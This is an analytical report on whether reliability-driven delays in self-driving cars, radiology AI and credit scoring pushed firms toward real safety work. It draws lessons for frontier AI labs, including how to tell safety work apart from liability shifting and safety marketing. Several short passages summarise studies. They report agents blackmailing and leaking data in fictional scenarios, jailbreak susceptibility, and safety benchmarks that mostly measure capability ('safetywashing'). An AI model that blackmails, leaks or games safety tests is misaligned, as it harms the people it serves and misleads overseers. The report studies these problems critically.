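# Did delays over reliability pay for real safety work? Self-driving cars, radiology AI, credit scoring and what they suggest for frontier AI labs

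## The claim and the three industries

One claim about frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, is that people will not deploy AI they cannot rely on, so developers must pay for safety before they can earn. Companies that build AI products have often had to wait because buyers, regulators or courts doubted that the product worked well enough. Buyers held off, regulators withheld permission, or courts made mistakes expensive. Reliability means how consistently a system does its task correctly in real use. A reliability delay is a period in which a firm withholds or restricts a product, or finds few buyers for it, mainly because people do not trust it to work well enough. Self-driving cars, software that reads medical scans and machine-learning models that score loan applicants have each gone through some version of this, so their history is relevant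 to the claim about frontier labs.

### Where the claim comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2023 blog post, *Want to win the AGI race?*, that even a developer who cared only about beating rivals or keeping ahead of China should spend much more on alignment, because failing at it could become "the binding constraint on deploying your AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and alignment means getting such a system to do what people intend.

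The argument depends more on a forecast about society than on one about consumers. Aschenbrenner recalled that society hardly seemed to notice covid in February 2020, yet the United States went into lockdown a few weeks later. Aschenbrenner expected the press, employees, company boards and the national security establishment to react similarly to AI once it became frightening enough. The reaction was expected to be clumsy, but Aschenbrenner thought this might even strengthen the case, since an over-cautious public would place more value on a convincing solution. On this view, nobody would let a firm release a system that people widely believed had a 10% chance of destroying humanity. The argument also applies to more ordinary risks, since a lab could hardly use a future GPT-7 across the economy if it could not ensure that the model obeyed the law. Aschenbrenner added in a footnote that if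 this barrier appears in even half of possible futures, alignment is already very valuable commercially.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, presented a version of the claim involving ordinary customers to Canadian members of parliament. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Aguirre said the main barrier to wider adoption of AI is that people do not trust the systems or feel they can rely on them. Aguirre proposed building tools for particular purposes and testing them for those uses, and said this would bring a large economic gain.

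The most useful reply to Aschenbrenner came from a commenter called Akash, under the LessWrong copy of *Want to win the AGI race?* Akash accepted that safety matters to a lab's commercial interests, but argued that only some safety problems hold back a lab's sales. No one has a commercial reason to solve the others, which are often more speculative. A lab that worked only on the first kind could end up trusting systems that merely appear safe. Another commenter defended Aschenbrenner, replying that the post relied on governments, public campaigns and perhaps industry standards as well as on customers, and that these would bring better tests than any consumer could run. The two sides disagree mostly about who will reject unsafe systems and how well they will be able to detect the problems.

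Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* illustrates Akash's worry with an invented history. Companies sell customer-service AI that gives false information and says offensive things. They train it to stop, the incidents become rarer, and some observers conclude that "the market takes care of it". Karnofsky objects that this training removes the faults people can detect but may leave a large risk in place. The story isn't evidence by itself, but it shows how a claim about paying for safety could be true for the kind of safety customers care about but not for the kind Akash cares about.

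### The rival expectation

A firm whose product people distrust can also look for something cheaper than safety work. Safety work here means research, engineering, testing or monitoring that lowers the chance or severity of harm, or measures it well enough to stop a release. The firm can shift liability, which moves the cost of failures to users, professionals, customers, insurers or the public without making failures rarer. It can use safety marketing, which means making public claims about safety that go beyond the evidence. Or it can try to influence the people who set the rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a member of the New York State Assembly who saw a long history of technology companies saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite.

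*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents a theoretical version of the same suspicion, in an economic model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. Splitting the same total resources among more firms pushes the industry towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Safety slows a firm down in this model, whereas Aschenbrenner sees it as what allows a firm to release its product.

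### Reliability is not safety

Both versions of the claim make it easy to confuse "people must be able to rely on it" with "it must be safe", which are different properties. A language model that writes working break-in code every time a thief asks is reliable, and that reliability makes it dangerous. A program that recommends films and guesses wrong half the time is unreliable, but its errors only waste a few minutes of the viewer's time.

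Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer for nearly forty years, argued in *Communications of the ACM* that a reliable system can still be unsafe. A chemical plant, for example, may produce chemicals very reliably while polluting everything around it. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but reusing it in the Ariane 5 caused an explosion and the loss of a satellite. In Leveson's experience, virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, meaning that the software met its specification but the specification was wrong. Testing a product against its specification cannot find that kind of fault.

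Some engineers draw a less sharp distinction between reliability and safety. Accendo Reliability's *Is There Really a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* cites Leveson's line that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Its author, who has worked in reliability for more than 35 years, grants that the link is indirect but argues that a reliable operation is inherently safer than an unreliable one. That seems right where the failure is itself the harm. A self-driving car becomes safer by missing fewer pedestrians, and a radiology AI by missing fewer brain bleeds. It is much less clearly right for a general-purpose model that someone can use to cause harm. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, criticises OpenAI on this point, arguing that training a model on human feedback makes its output more acceptable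 and more reliable but has little to do with safety engineering.

### Automated driving

An automated driving system steers, brakes and watches the road in place of a person. Regulators and passengers can both reject such a system. California, for example, requires a company to get state permits before it carries paying passengers in a driverless car. Federal regulators can force a recall, and passengers can refuse to ride. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, but Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened fully driverless rides to the general public around Phoenix only in October 2020. The Robot Report noted that Tesla, which sells cars to private owners, had to backtrack on Elon Musk's claim that its cars would soon drive themselves everywhere. At the time, the cars still needed a driver's full attention. The delay kept driverless cars off the road for years, but driver-assistance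 features stayed on sale throughout.

The industry describes these differences with six levels defined by the engineering body SAE International. Its standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts systems by how much of the driving they do while switched on.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
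| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives | Lane centering or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives, watching the road throughout | Lane centering with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | All the driving, in limited conditions | Takes over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | All the driving, in limited conditions, including coping when something goes wrong | Nothing | Local driverless taxi |
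| 5 | All the driving, everywhere | Nothing | None in public service |

The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Below it, the chart *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) says "you are driving", even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering. A Level 2 car is therefore a supervised system, and the person who must watch and correct it may be blamed for its errors. A higher level does not mean that a system works in more places. EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* points out that a Level 2 assistant may work on more roads than a Level 3 feature, and that a driverless taxi may serve one district but not the streets just outside it.

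### Radiology

Radiology AI looks for signs of disease on scans, moves urgent cases up the queue, sharpens images or takes measurements. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to let a product on the market, and then each hospital or practice can refuse to buy it. Buyers limited the use of AI more than the FDA did. Ridley's *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?* reports that only about a third of radiologists surveyed by the American College of Radiology in spring 2020 said they used AI in their practice. Even that may be too high, because some respondents probably counted older detection software for mammograms. About 94% of users said their AI performed inconsistently, and 95% would not trust it to run by itself, yet most were satisfied with it overall. AI has since become common in Britain, where 75% of radiology departments used it in 2025, up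 from 69% a year before, according to Royal College of Radiologists figures in AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. A department counts as a user if anyone in it uses AI for anything, so the British and American figures can't be combined to show a trend.

The FDA usually permits the sale of AI devices through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Of the 1,430 AI devices on the agency's list through the end of 2025, 1,376 were cleared this way and only 54 came through more rigorous routes, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports that the list included 1,039 radiology tools by early December 2025, nearly 80% of the total at the time. Clearance is a release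 gate, a test or approval that a product must pass before sale, and AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the agency on its "focused review" of safety and effectiveness. But similarity to an older product is weak evidence of how well a new one will work on a particular hospital's patients and scanners.

### Credit scoring

A credit-scoring model predicts how likely an applicant is to fall behind on a loan, and lenders use the prediction to approve or refuse the application and to set the interest rate and credit limit. The traditional method is logistic regression, a statistical formula with a modest number of inputs. Machine learning finds more complex patterns. For example, a recent missed payment may signal much less risk on a card the customer hardly uses than on one in constant use. A lender's own risk staff can reject a model before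 bank supervisors have reason to object to it as unsound, and consumer law limits what lenders may do with it. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which a nonprofit drew up with a group of banks, says that American financial firms adopted machine learning for fraud detection decades ago but moved more slowly in lending decisions, banks especially, for regulatory and technical reasons. Banks still make little use of generative AI, or of models that keep learning while in operation, in lending decisions because of concerns that they cannot manage the risks.

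Whenever lenders discuss these models, their legal duty to explain credit refusals comes up. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice, generally within 30 days, that gives the specific principal reasons or offers to supply them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out this rule in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which states that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, however odd they look. If the age of the applicant's car counted, the lender must say so in the notice, but need not explain how or why it counted.

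This is easy with a traditional scorecard, where each factor earns points. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average among people who only just passed, and list the largest shortfalls. A machine-learning model in which one factor's weight depends on several others has no fixed points to compare. The duty therefore slowed the technology for a reason that only partly concerns reliability, because how easily a model can be explained doesn't determine how well it predicts.

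### Delays with other causes

Many AI products sell slowly for reasons unrelated to their errors. In the American College of Radiology survey, 80% of the radiologists who did not use AI saw no benefit in it, and about a third could not justify the expense or had no say in purchases. The survey report also cites a lack of reimbursement, since a practice that cannot bill an insurer for the software has to pay for it itself. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, staff at a Swedish hospital described licences and hardware costing "millions", hundreds of competing products and IT departments that stopped projects. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) names trust as one factor alongside cost and integration. *AI Adoption, Adaptation, and Workforce Sustainability in Medical Imaging*,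 a review of 69 studies, found that 59% identified perceived benefits as a driver of adoption, while 41% centred on trust.

Credit looks similar. Experian, a credit bureau, and the research firm Forrester surveyed 1,195 senior decision-makers in 11 markets across Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Just over a third of organisations had adopted advanced machine learning for credit risk, according to a summary by the SME Finance Forum (2026). American notice rules cannot explain slow adoption in those markets. Fintech News Switzerland reported that the most common obstacle to machine learning, named by 55% of respondents, was the time and resources needed to implement it.

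These causes need to be separated from distrust because they call for different responses from a firm. If hospitals refuse a scan reader because no insurer pays for it, the maker's best response is to persuade insurers to cover it. If the software works poorly with the hospital's computers, the maker needs to improve the integration, and if the price is too high, it needs to lower it. None of these steps makes the software less likely to miss a tumour. Because such delays give a firm no particular reason to do safety work, the amount it does neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

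The sorting will never be clean, because people can give the same survey answer for different reasons. One radiologist may see no benefit in AI because they already have all the help they need. Another may see none because they tried a product that raised so many false alarms that checking them took longer than reading the scans. Only the second would change their mind if the product made fewer mistakes.

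## How to tell safety work from liability shifting and marketing

A firm waiting for customers can do safety work, shift liability and exaggerate its safety record in the same year, often through different departments. Calling the whole firm responsible or irresponsible would hide most of this. It is more useful to examine one product and one delay in six steps, starting with whether the delay is relevant.

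### 1. Show that reliability caused the delay

It helps to know who refused the product, what reason they gave, and whether the product advanced once the firm had dealt with that reason. The last of these is usually the most informative. For example, a hospital might turn down a scan reader, saying it raises too many false alarms. If the maker halves the false alarms and the hospital buys it, false alarms were probably the obstacle. If the hospital then objects to the price instead, false alarms may never have been the obstacle.

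Regulators' decisions, permit conditions and hospitals' tender documents are good evidence, because the people who refused had to give a written reason. But they leave out firms that withdrew an application before anyone could reject it. Surveys cover more buyers, but the answers are harder to interpret. A firm's own explanation is the weakest evidence, since a company whose product is unfinished may find it convenient to blame a regulator or say it is being careful.

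Some refusals concern safety but have little to do with reliability. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of a newly released Anthropic model on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine AI companies. A government could order such a suspension even if the model worked exactly as its maker intended.

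### 2. Find out what the money bought

Company accounts rarely separate spending on safety from spending on performance. Epoch AI, a research group, divides spending at three AI companies into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. R&D World reports Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 as a single figure, $9.74 billion. Even a large total doesn't show how much of the money went to safety work.

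Staff lists are more useful if they show what people work on. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety, and how many of those worked on immediate product safety rather than longer-term research. Five companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, which was "10+", all on product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" compared with the money going into more powerful systems. Job titles can hide safety work or overstate it, since an engineer who makes a car brake earlier may belong to a performance team, and a safety team may mostly answer press questions.

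Papers can be weak evidence of safety work, since a firm can publish a method and never use it. They are also hard to count. Finke (2026), in *how much of ai labs research is safety*, had a language model sort the titles of 378 publications from three leading labs by topic. Commenters pointed out that the count missed many posts on a separate blog that one lab keeps for alignment work. They also said that labs publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so the safety share of their publications may be very different from the safety share of their work. Finke had already called the measure's connection to the real question dubious. Patents have a similar weakness, because a patent shows only that a firm wanted to own a method, and it may even stop competitors from using it. Both papers and patents are stronger evidence when the firm uses the method in its product.

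### 3. Ask whether a bad result could stop a release, and whether one ever did

A written threshold, the name of whoever can enforce it, and the dates of the tests can help distinguish safety work from liability shifting and marketing. The dates matter because a test can't delay a release that has already happened. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished their safety tests of its model only after the model was in broad use inside the company, so those tests could still have delayed the public release but not the internal one. It also matters who can stop a release. In its index, the institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Written rules can also change, and the institute found that four leading labs had weakened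 or dropped pledges to pause.

A firm that has never delayed a release may make excellent products, or it may use release tests that no product could fail. Its internal test logs would help distinguish the two, because they show how many versions it rejected before setting a release date. Announcing a delay as a safety measure doesn't prove that the firm did safety work, since products also run late for lack of chips or staff. The claim is more convincing if the firm can identify the bad result and what it changed before going ahead.

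Recall filings show that checks before release missed a fault and that someone caught it later. A long list of recalls may mean that the product is dangerous, or that the maker reports small faults promptly. The number and severity of faults relative to the number of products in use is a better measure.

### 4. Ask who pays when the product fails

A firm's contracts are the first thing to check, since they may cap what it will pay, require the customer to cover claims against the firm, or make a person confirm every output and so take the blame for errors. Such a clause isn't liability shifting if it makes failures rarer. For example, a hospital that must keep its scanner calibrated, and pay for errors when it doesn't, has a reason to prevent those errors. But making a doctor answer for every tumour the software misses does little except change who pays if the doctor has no time to reread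 the scans.

The standard contract on a firm's website may differ from what large customers negotiate, and a court may refuse to enforce it. Court records are better evidence of who paid. But many disputes end in private settlements, a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and a judgment may concern a version the firm stopped selling years ago. Accepting liability also does not prove that a product is safe, because a firm can afford to accept it when victims rarely sue or claims are small.

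### 5. Look for outcomes measured by someone the firm does not pay

The best evidence of real safety work is a fall in harm, such as crashes per mile or missed tumours per thousand scans, counted by people whose income does not depend on the result. There is little evidence of this kind for general-purpose AI. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, found that the public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That rise could reflect wider use of AI or more careful reporting, so it does not show whether AI became more dangerous. Even test results are often missing. Developers disclosed safety evaluations for only four of the 13 AI agents with the highest levels of autonomy, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack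 basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

Outside testing is often less independent than it sounds. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays its outside evaluators, but never on condition that they reach a particular conclusion. DeepMind and OpenAI each have the final say on what goes into their own reports about a model. A paid study can still be useful, but payment makes it more important to know who could block publication. Unpaid judges have their own leanings. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's index relies largely on public documents and company disclosures, and the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk.

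A benchmark, a standard test used to compare models, measures harm only indirectly. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their designers already knew about. In 79%, the main result is a pass-or-fail rate that ignores how bad each failure would be and how often the situation arises. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, had similar refusal rates for test requests involving self-harm (about 98%) and hateful ones (95%). When Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by how often such requests occur in real chats, the estimated exposure to hateful content was roughly six times as high as exposure to self-harm content.

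On some safety benchmarks, a model can beat other models without being able to tell safe from unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1+π). On R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

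### 6. Ask what the firm would have done without the delay

A firm might have done the same safety work without a delay because the law required it, because its engineers had already planned it, or because new technology made it cheap. Only work beyond that should be attributed to the delay. Useful comparisons include the firm's plans from before the delay, competitors that faced no delay, and the firm's own products in less strict markets. If a company includes a safety check only in markets where a regulator requires it, the requirement is probably the cause.

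All of these comparisons are imperfect because competitors differ in money and talent, early plans tend to be optimistic, and a delay that hits a whole industry leaves no unaffected firm to compare with. The hardest part is separating a firm's safety work from improvements that the technology would have brought anyway.

### When capability and safety improve together

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that major labs often present benchmark results as signs of safety progress when they release new models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how much of this progress was just the models becoming more capable. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and calculated the weighted combination of scores that varied most between the models, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71%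 of the variation, so they used it as a capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
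| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. A lab could raise those scores by training a bigger model and advertise the result as safety progress. They called this safetywashing, and wanted firms to claim safety progress only for improvements beyond those expected from greater capability.

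This standard seems too strict for some products. *Safetywashing* mentions the argument that making self-driving cars more robust is really capability research, because they are not robust enough to be widespread. The paper lists this among intuitive arguments it considers unreliable. But a more reliable car also hits fewer pedestrians, and it would be odd to deny that this is safety work just because it also helped sales. A correlation across models also can't show what caused the better scores. Labs that train the most capable models may also put more effort into safety training, so a benchmark could correlate with capability partly because that training worked.

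The argument is stronger for general-purpose models. Later research on AI agents suggests that more capable models aren't reliably safer. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, Wang and colleagues found that scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. With about 40 models, the last two figures became −0.16 and 0.34, so neither is very stable. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety by developer, as one would expect if developers' choices matter, though the study can't prove that they do.

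Other reviews report similar findings. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several benchmarks with preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater general capability would predict.

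It is reasonable to count an improvement as safety work if it reduces harm in the product's actual use, even if it also improves performance. Whether the delay led to the improvement is a separate question. Where possible, comparing the same model with and without the safety measure removes the effect of switching to a more capable model.

### An invented case

Suppose a firm called Pellworth sells software that checks hospital prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. It has published ten safety papers, its contracts cap its liability, and it has never delayed a release. These three facts aren't enough to tell whether its safety work is real, though they look like signs of marketing and liability shifting.

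Forty hospitals tried the first version and 30 turned it down. Of those 30, 22 wrote that it missed too many dangerous combinations. It missed 6% at the time. Two years later it missed 2%, and 15 of the 22 bought it, so reliability was probably the main cause of the delay.

Pellworth's research spending doubled to $40 million over those two years, but the company gave no breakdown. Six of its 60 new engineers work on testing and monitoring. Seven of the ten papers report only that a larger model did better on a general accuracy test. The other three describe a way to pass uncertain cases to a pharmacist, which the product uses. Pellworth's safety committee objected to two of the company's nine releases, and the chief executive overruled it both times. The contract caps liability at one year's fees, or $200,000, so if a poisoning costs $2 million, the hospital must pay the other $1.8 million.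 The 2% figure comes from Pellworth's own test, and no outsider has counted harmed patients. A competitor in a country where hospitals bought such software from the start cut its misses from 6% to 3%, mostly by switching to a newer general-purpose model.

On this evidence, the delay accounts for perhaps one percentage point of the four-point improvement, possibly through the pharmacist system. Pellworth also shifted most of the cost of a serious failure onto hospitals. Advertising ten papers as proof of safety would be marketing. The overruled committee counts against Pellworth more than the unbroken release record does, because someone saw the warnings and released the product anyway. Patients may still be much safer than two years ago, but most of that improvement would probably have come without the delay.

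| New finding | How the verdict changes |
|---|---|
| The 15 hospitals bought after a price cut, before the software improved | The case is no longer evidence about reliability delays |
| Test logs show that Pellworth rejected 14 versions before they reached the committee | Bad results do stop some versions, so the unbroken release record matters less |
| Most hospitals negotiated the liability cap away | Pellworth shifted much less of the cost than its standard contract suggests |
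| Researchers whom Pellworth doesn't pay find fewer poisonings where pharmacists receive the uncertain cases | The pharmacist system is real safety work, whatever the other seven papers are worth |
| The same researchers find that the software misses 5% of dangerous combinations in ordinary use | The improvement is much smaller, and advertising the 2% figure for ordinary use is safety marketing |
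| The competitor still misses 6% | The delay may deserve credit for all four points |

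## When a delay gives a firm reason to pay for safety

A firm that could make its product safer has to compare the price of the work with what failures will cost it and what it loses while customers stay away. A small model puts these costs into one sum. The firm chooses its safety spending, s, to make this total as small as possible:

s + (1 − t) p(s) L + D(s)

The chance of a failure is p(s), which falls as the firm spends more, and L is the harm from a failure, in dollars. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, or the average loss to everyone. Other people, such as customers, patients or insurers, bear a share t of that harm, so the firm pays only the remaining 1 − t. D(s) is the income the firm loses while the product is delayed. It depends on s because safety work may end the delay.

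Shifting liability raises t but doesn't change the harm. A reliability delay works through D. In these terms, Aschenbrenner argues that D will be very large for frontier labs and that only real safety work will reduce it.

### A worked example

Suppose a fix costs $30 million and cuts expected harm from $100 million to $40 million. A firm that bears all the harm saves $60 million, so it pays for the fix. If its contracts move 60% of the harm to others, it saves only $24 million and is $6 million better off without the fix. But if the fix would also end a delay that costs the firm more than $6 million, the firm pays for it. The more harm a firm has shifted, the longer the delay has to be to justify the fix. With 90% of the harm on others, the fix saves the firm only $6 million, so the delay must cost it more than $24 million.

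The model understates a firm's reason to pay for safety when buyers understand the risk. A hospital that expects to pay for a radiology AI's mistakes will offer less for it or refuse to buy it, so the maker bears some of the cost it had shifted to the hospital. Pedestrians hit by a self-driving car can't push costs back this way, because they had no chance to bargain with its maker beforehand.

### When the firm can pass the gate without the fix

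The delay helps only if the firm needs the fix to end it. Suppose the delay costs the firm $50 million and others still bear 60% of the harm. The firm could also end the delay by spending $5 million on a flattering demonstration that makes the product no safer.

| Choice | Spending | Firm's share of expected harm | Income lost to the delay | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $40 million | $50 million | $90 million |
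| Make the fix | $30 million | $16 million | $0 | $46 million |
| Stage the demonstration | $5 million | $40 million | $0 | $45 million |

The firm saves $1 million by staging the demonstration instead of making the fix, while everyone else expects to lose $36 million more. Even if a delay cost the firm $500 million, its choice would be the same, because the demonstration and the fix both avoid the delay. The firm prefers the demonstration whenever it costs less than $6 million, so the useful reform is to make the gate harder to pass without the fix. If nobody yet knows how to make the fix, the firm would pay up to $50 million for the demonstration.

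### What manufacturers did when they bore more of the harm

If the model is roughly right, firms that bear more of the harm should do more to prevent it. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers' liability insurance costs in the early 1980s with their research and development (R&D) spending relative to the size of the business. They estimated that liability costs at the average level raised this ratio by 15%. The effect was positive at low and moderate costs but negative at very high ones. It was also stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

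This is a correlation across firms. Makers of complicated, dangerous machines may both pay more for insurance and need more research, regardless of the law. The study also did not measure how much of the research made anything safer.

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have since looked more closely at which products liability encourages. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, describe a firm that might replace an old technology, O, with a new one, N. Each technology earns an expected profit b and injures someone with probability r, and each injury costs the firm H. The firm's best research effort is then

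(b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)H.

A higher H increases the effort if the new technology is safer than the old one and reduces it if the new technology is riskier. Liability can therefore encourage safety research while discouraging other inventions.

*Punishing Robots* also reviews Galasso and Luo's earlier study of American states that capped what patients could win from doctors for losses such as pain and suffering. Using data from 1985 to 2005, they found that the caps were associated with a 15% fall in medical device patents. The fall was largest in fields where patients were most likely to sue, and the caps did not seem to affect the best patents. Galasso and Luo suggest that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits wanted fewer devices that help them avoid mistakes. The device makers' liability had not changed, so the pressure for safety must have reached them through their customers.

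### Implants and the suppliers who left

A firm can also cut its costs by no longer selling the product, an option the model leaves out. Viscusi gives the example of the drug company G. D. Searle, which spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending its Copper-7 contraceptive against four lawsuits. The product's annual sales were only $11 million, and Searle discontinued it.

The same thing happened on a much larger scale with medical implants. Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s. Surgeons found that the joints were breaking up and damaging bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each device. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but this took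 ten years and cost over $40 million, compared with total revenue of a few thousand dollars from the jaw implants.

DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and several other large suppliers left too. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers. Many of the rest made buyers promise to cover any claims and prove in advance that they could afford to.

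Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, which were the subject of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers, who could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants is a less likely explanation. Congress exempted suppliers from most such liability in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

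DuPont sold a general-purpose material and knew little about jaw joints, so it could do little to make the implants safer. In the model's terms, its share of the harm went up but its spending could hardly reduce p. Some of the lost implants might have injured people, so the fall in patents isn't a pure loss, but it is hard to see how the lawsuits against DuPont made implants safer.

### CT scanners after the overdoses

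In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during CT brain scans. Its staff had introduced the error when they reconfigured a scanner. More cases came to light, and the *New York Times* ran over 20 articles on medical radiation in two years. Galasso and Luo write in Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* that the FDA found the scanner makers, GE and Toshiba, had broken none of its rules, and that the courts cleared them of liability.

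The makers therefore faced little risk of paying damages, but their customers were worried. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, found that high-radiation procedures for Medicare patients fell by about 20% relative to other imaging. Hospitals also became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Galasso and Luo (2020), in *Online Appendices*, show that FDA approval times for radiation devices also lengthened from late 2009 relative to those for other devices. Scanners stayed on sale throughout, so this delay was milder than the one that kept driverless cars off the road.

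To see how makers responded, Galasso and Luo compared eight patent categories concerned with radiation safety, such as shielding and exposure control, with 132 other categories for the same kinds of machine between 2005 and 2015. After the scandal, each safety category gained about 1.8 more patents a year than the other categories. Galasso and Luo estimated that each would have had about 1.6 a year without the scandal, so patenting rose by roughly 110% from a small base. Comparisons with other kinds of medical device mostly showed increases of 56% to 87%. The strictest comparison, which excluded every firm that patented in both groups, showed an increase of 36%. Applications to the FDA to sell new radiation devices rose by 30%, and the increase came from products whose summaries mentioned the radiation dose.

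Some of the new features were cheap, such as a dose display and an alarm when the dose went too high. The larger change was iterative reconstruction, in which a computer starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step. It can cut the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce one slice, against 30 seconds for the usual method. Even after 2010 it was slower, and its images looked so artificial that radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them. Before the scandal, buyers had mostly wanted speed and sharp images.

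This is the best evidence in this report that worried buyers can make firms pay for safety. Hospitals can measure radiation doses, so a scanner maker could not easily win them back with a flattering demonstration. But faster computers were making iterative reconstruction more practical anyway, and the patent comparisons cannot fully rule out that explanation for the firms' work. Galasso and Luo also counted patents, products and scans, not how many patients avoided an overdose or a cancer.

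Large firms were better placed to respond. In the published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, large and small firms increased their patenting to a similar degree, but large firms introduced more new products and did more with the radical fix.

### What newer studies add

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 to see what happened when people sued them. The cases lasted about seven years on average. During a case, the sued firm was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the disputed category, and the drop for its rivals in that category was about half as large. Applications recovered soon after the cases ended.

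By contrast, firms filed more safety-related patents while the lawsuits were active, then returned to their old level afterwards. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of the reported problems with devices the firms introduced during and after the lawsuits. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the researchers did not know how often doctors used each device, and doctors may have avoided using the disputed ones on the sickest patients.

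Lawsuits can also delay a fix. A plaintiff's lawyer may present a redesign as evidence that the original was defective, so legal advisers tell firms to think carefully before changing a product during a case.

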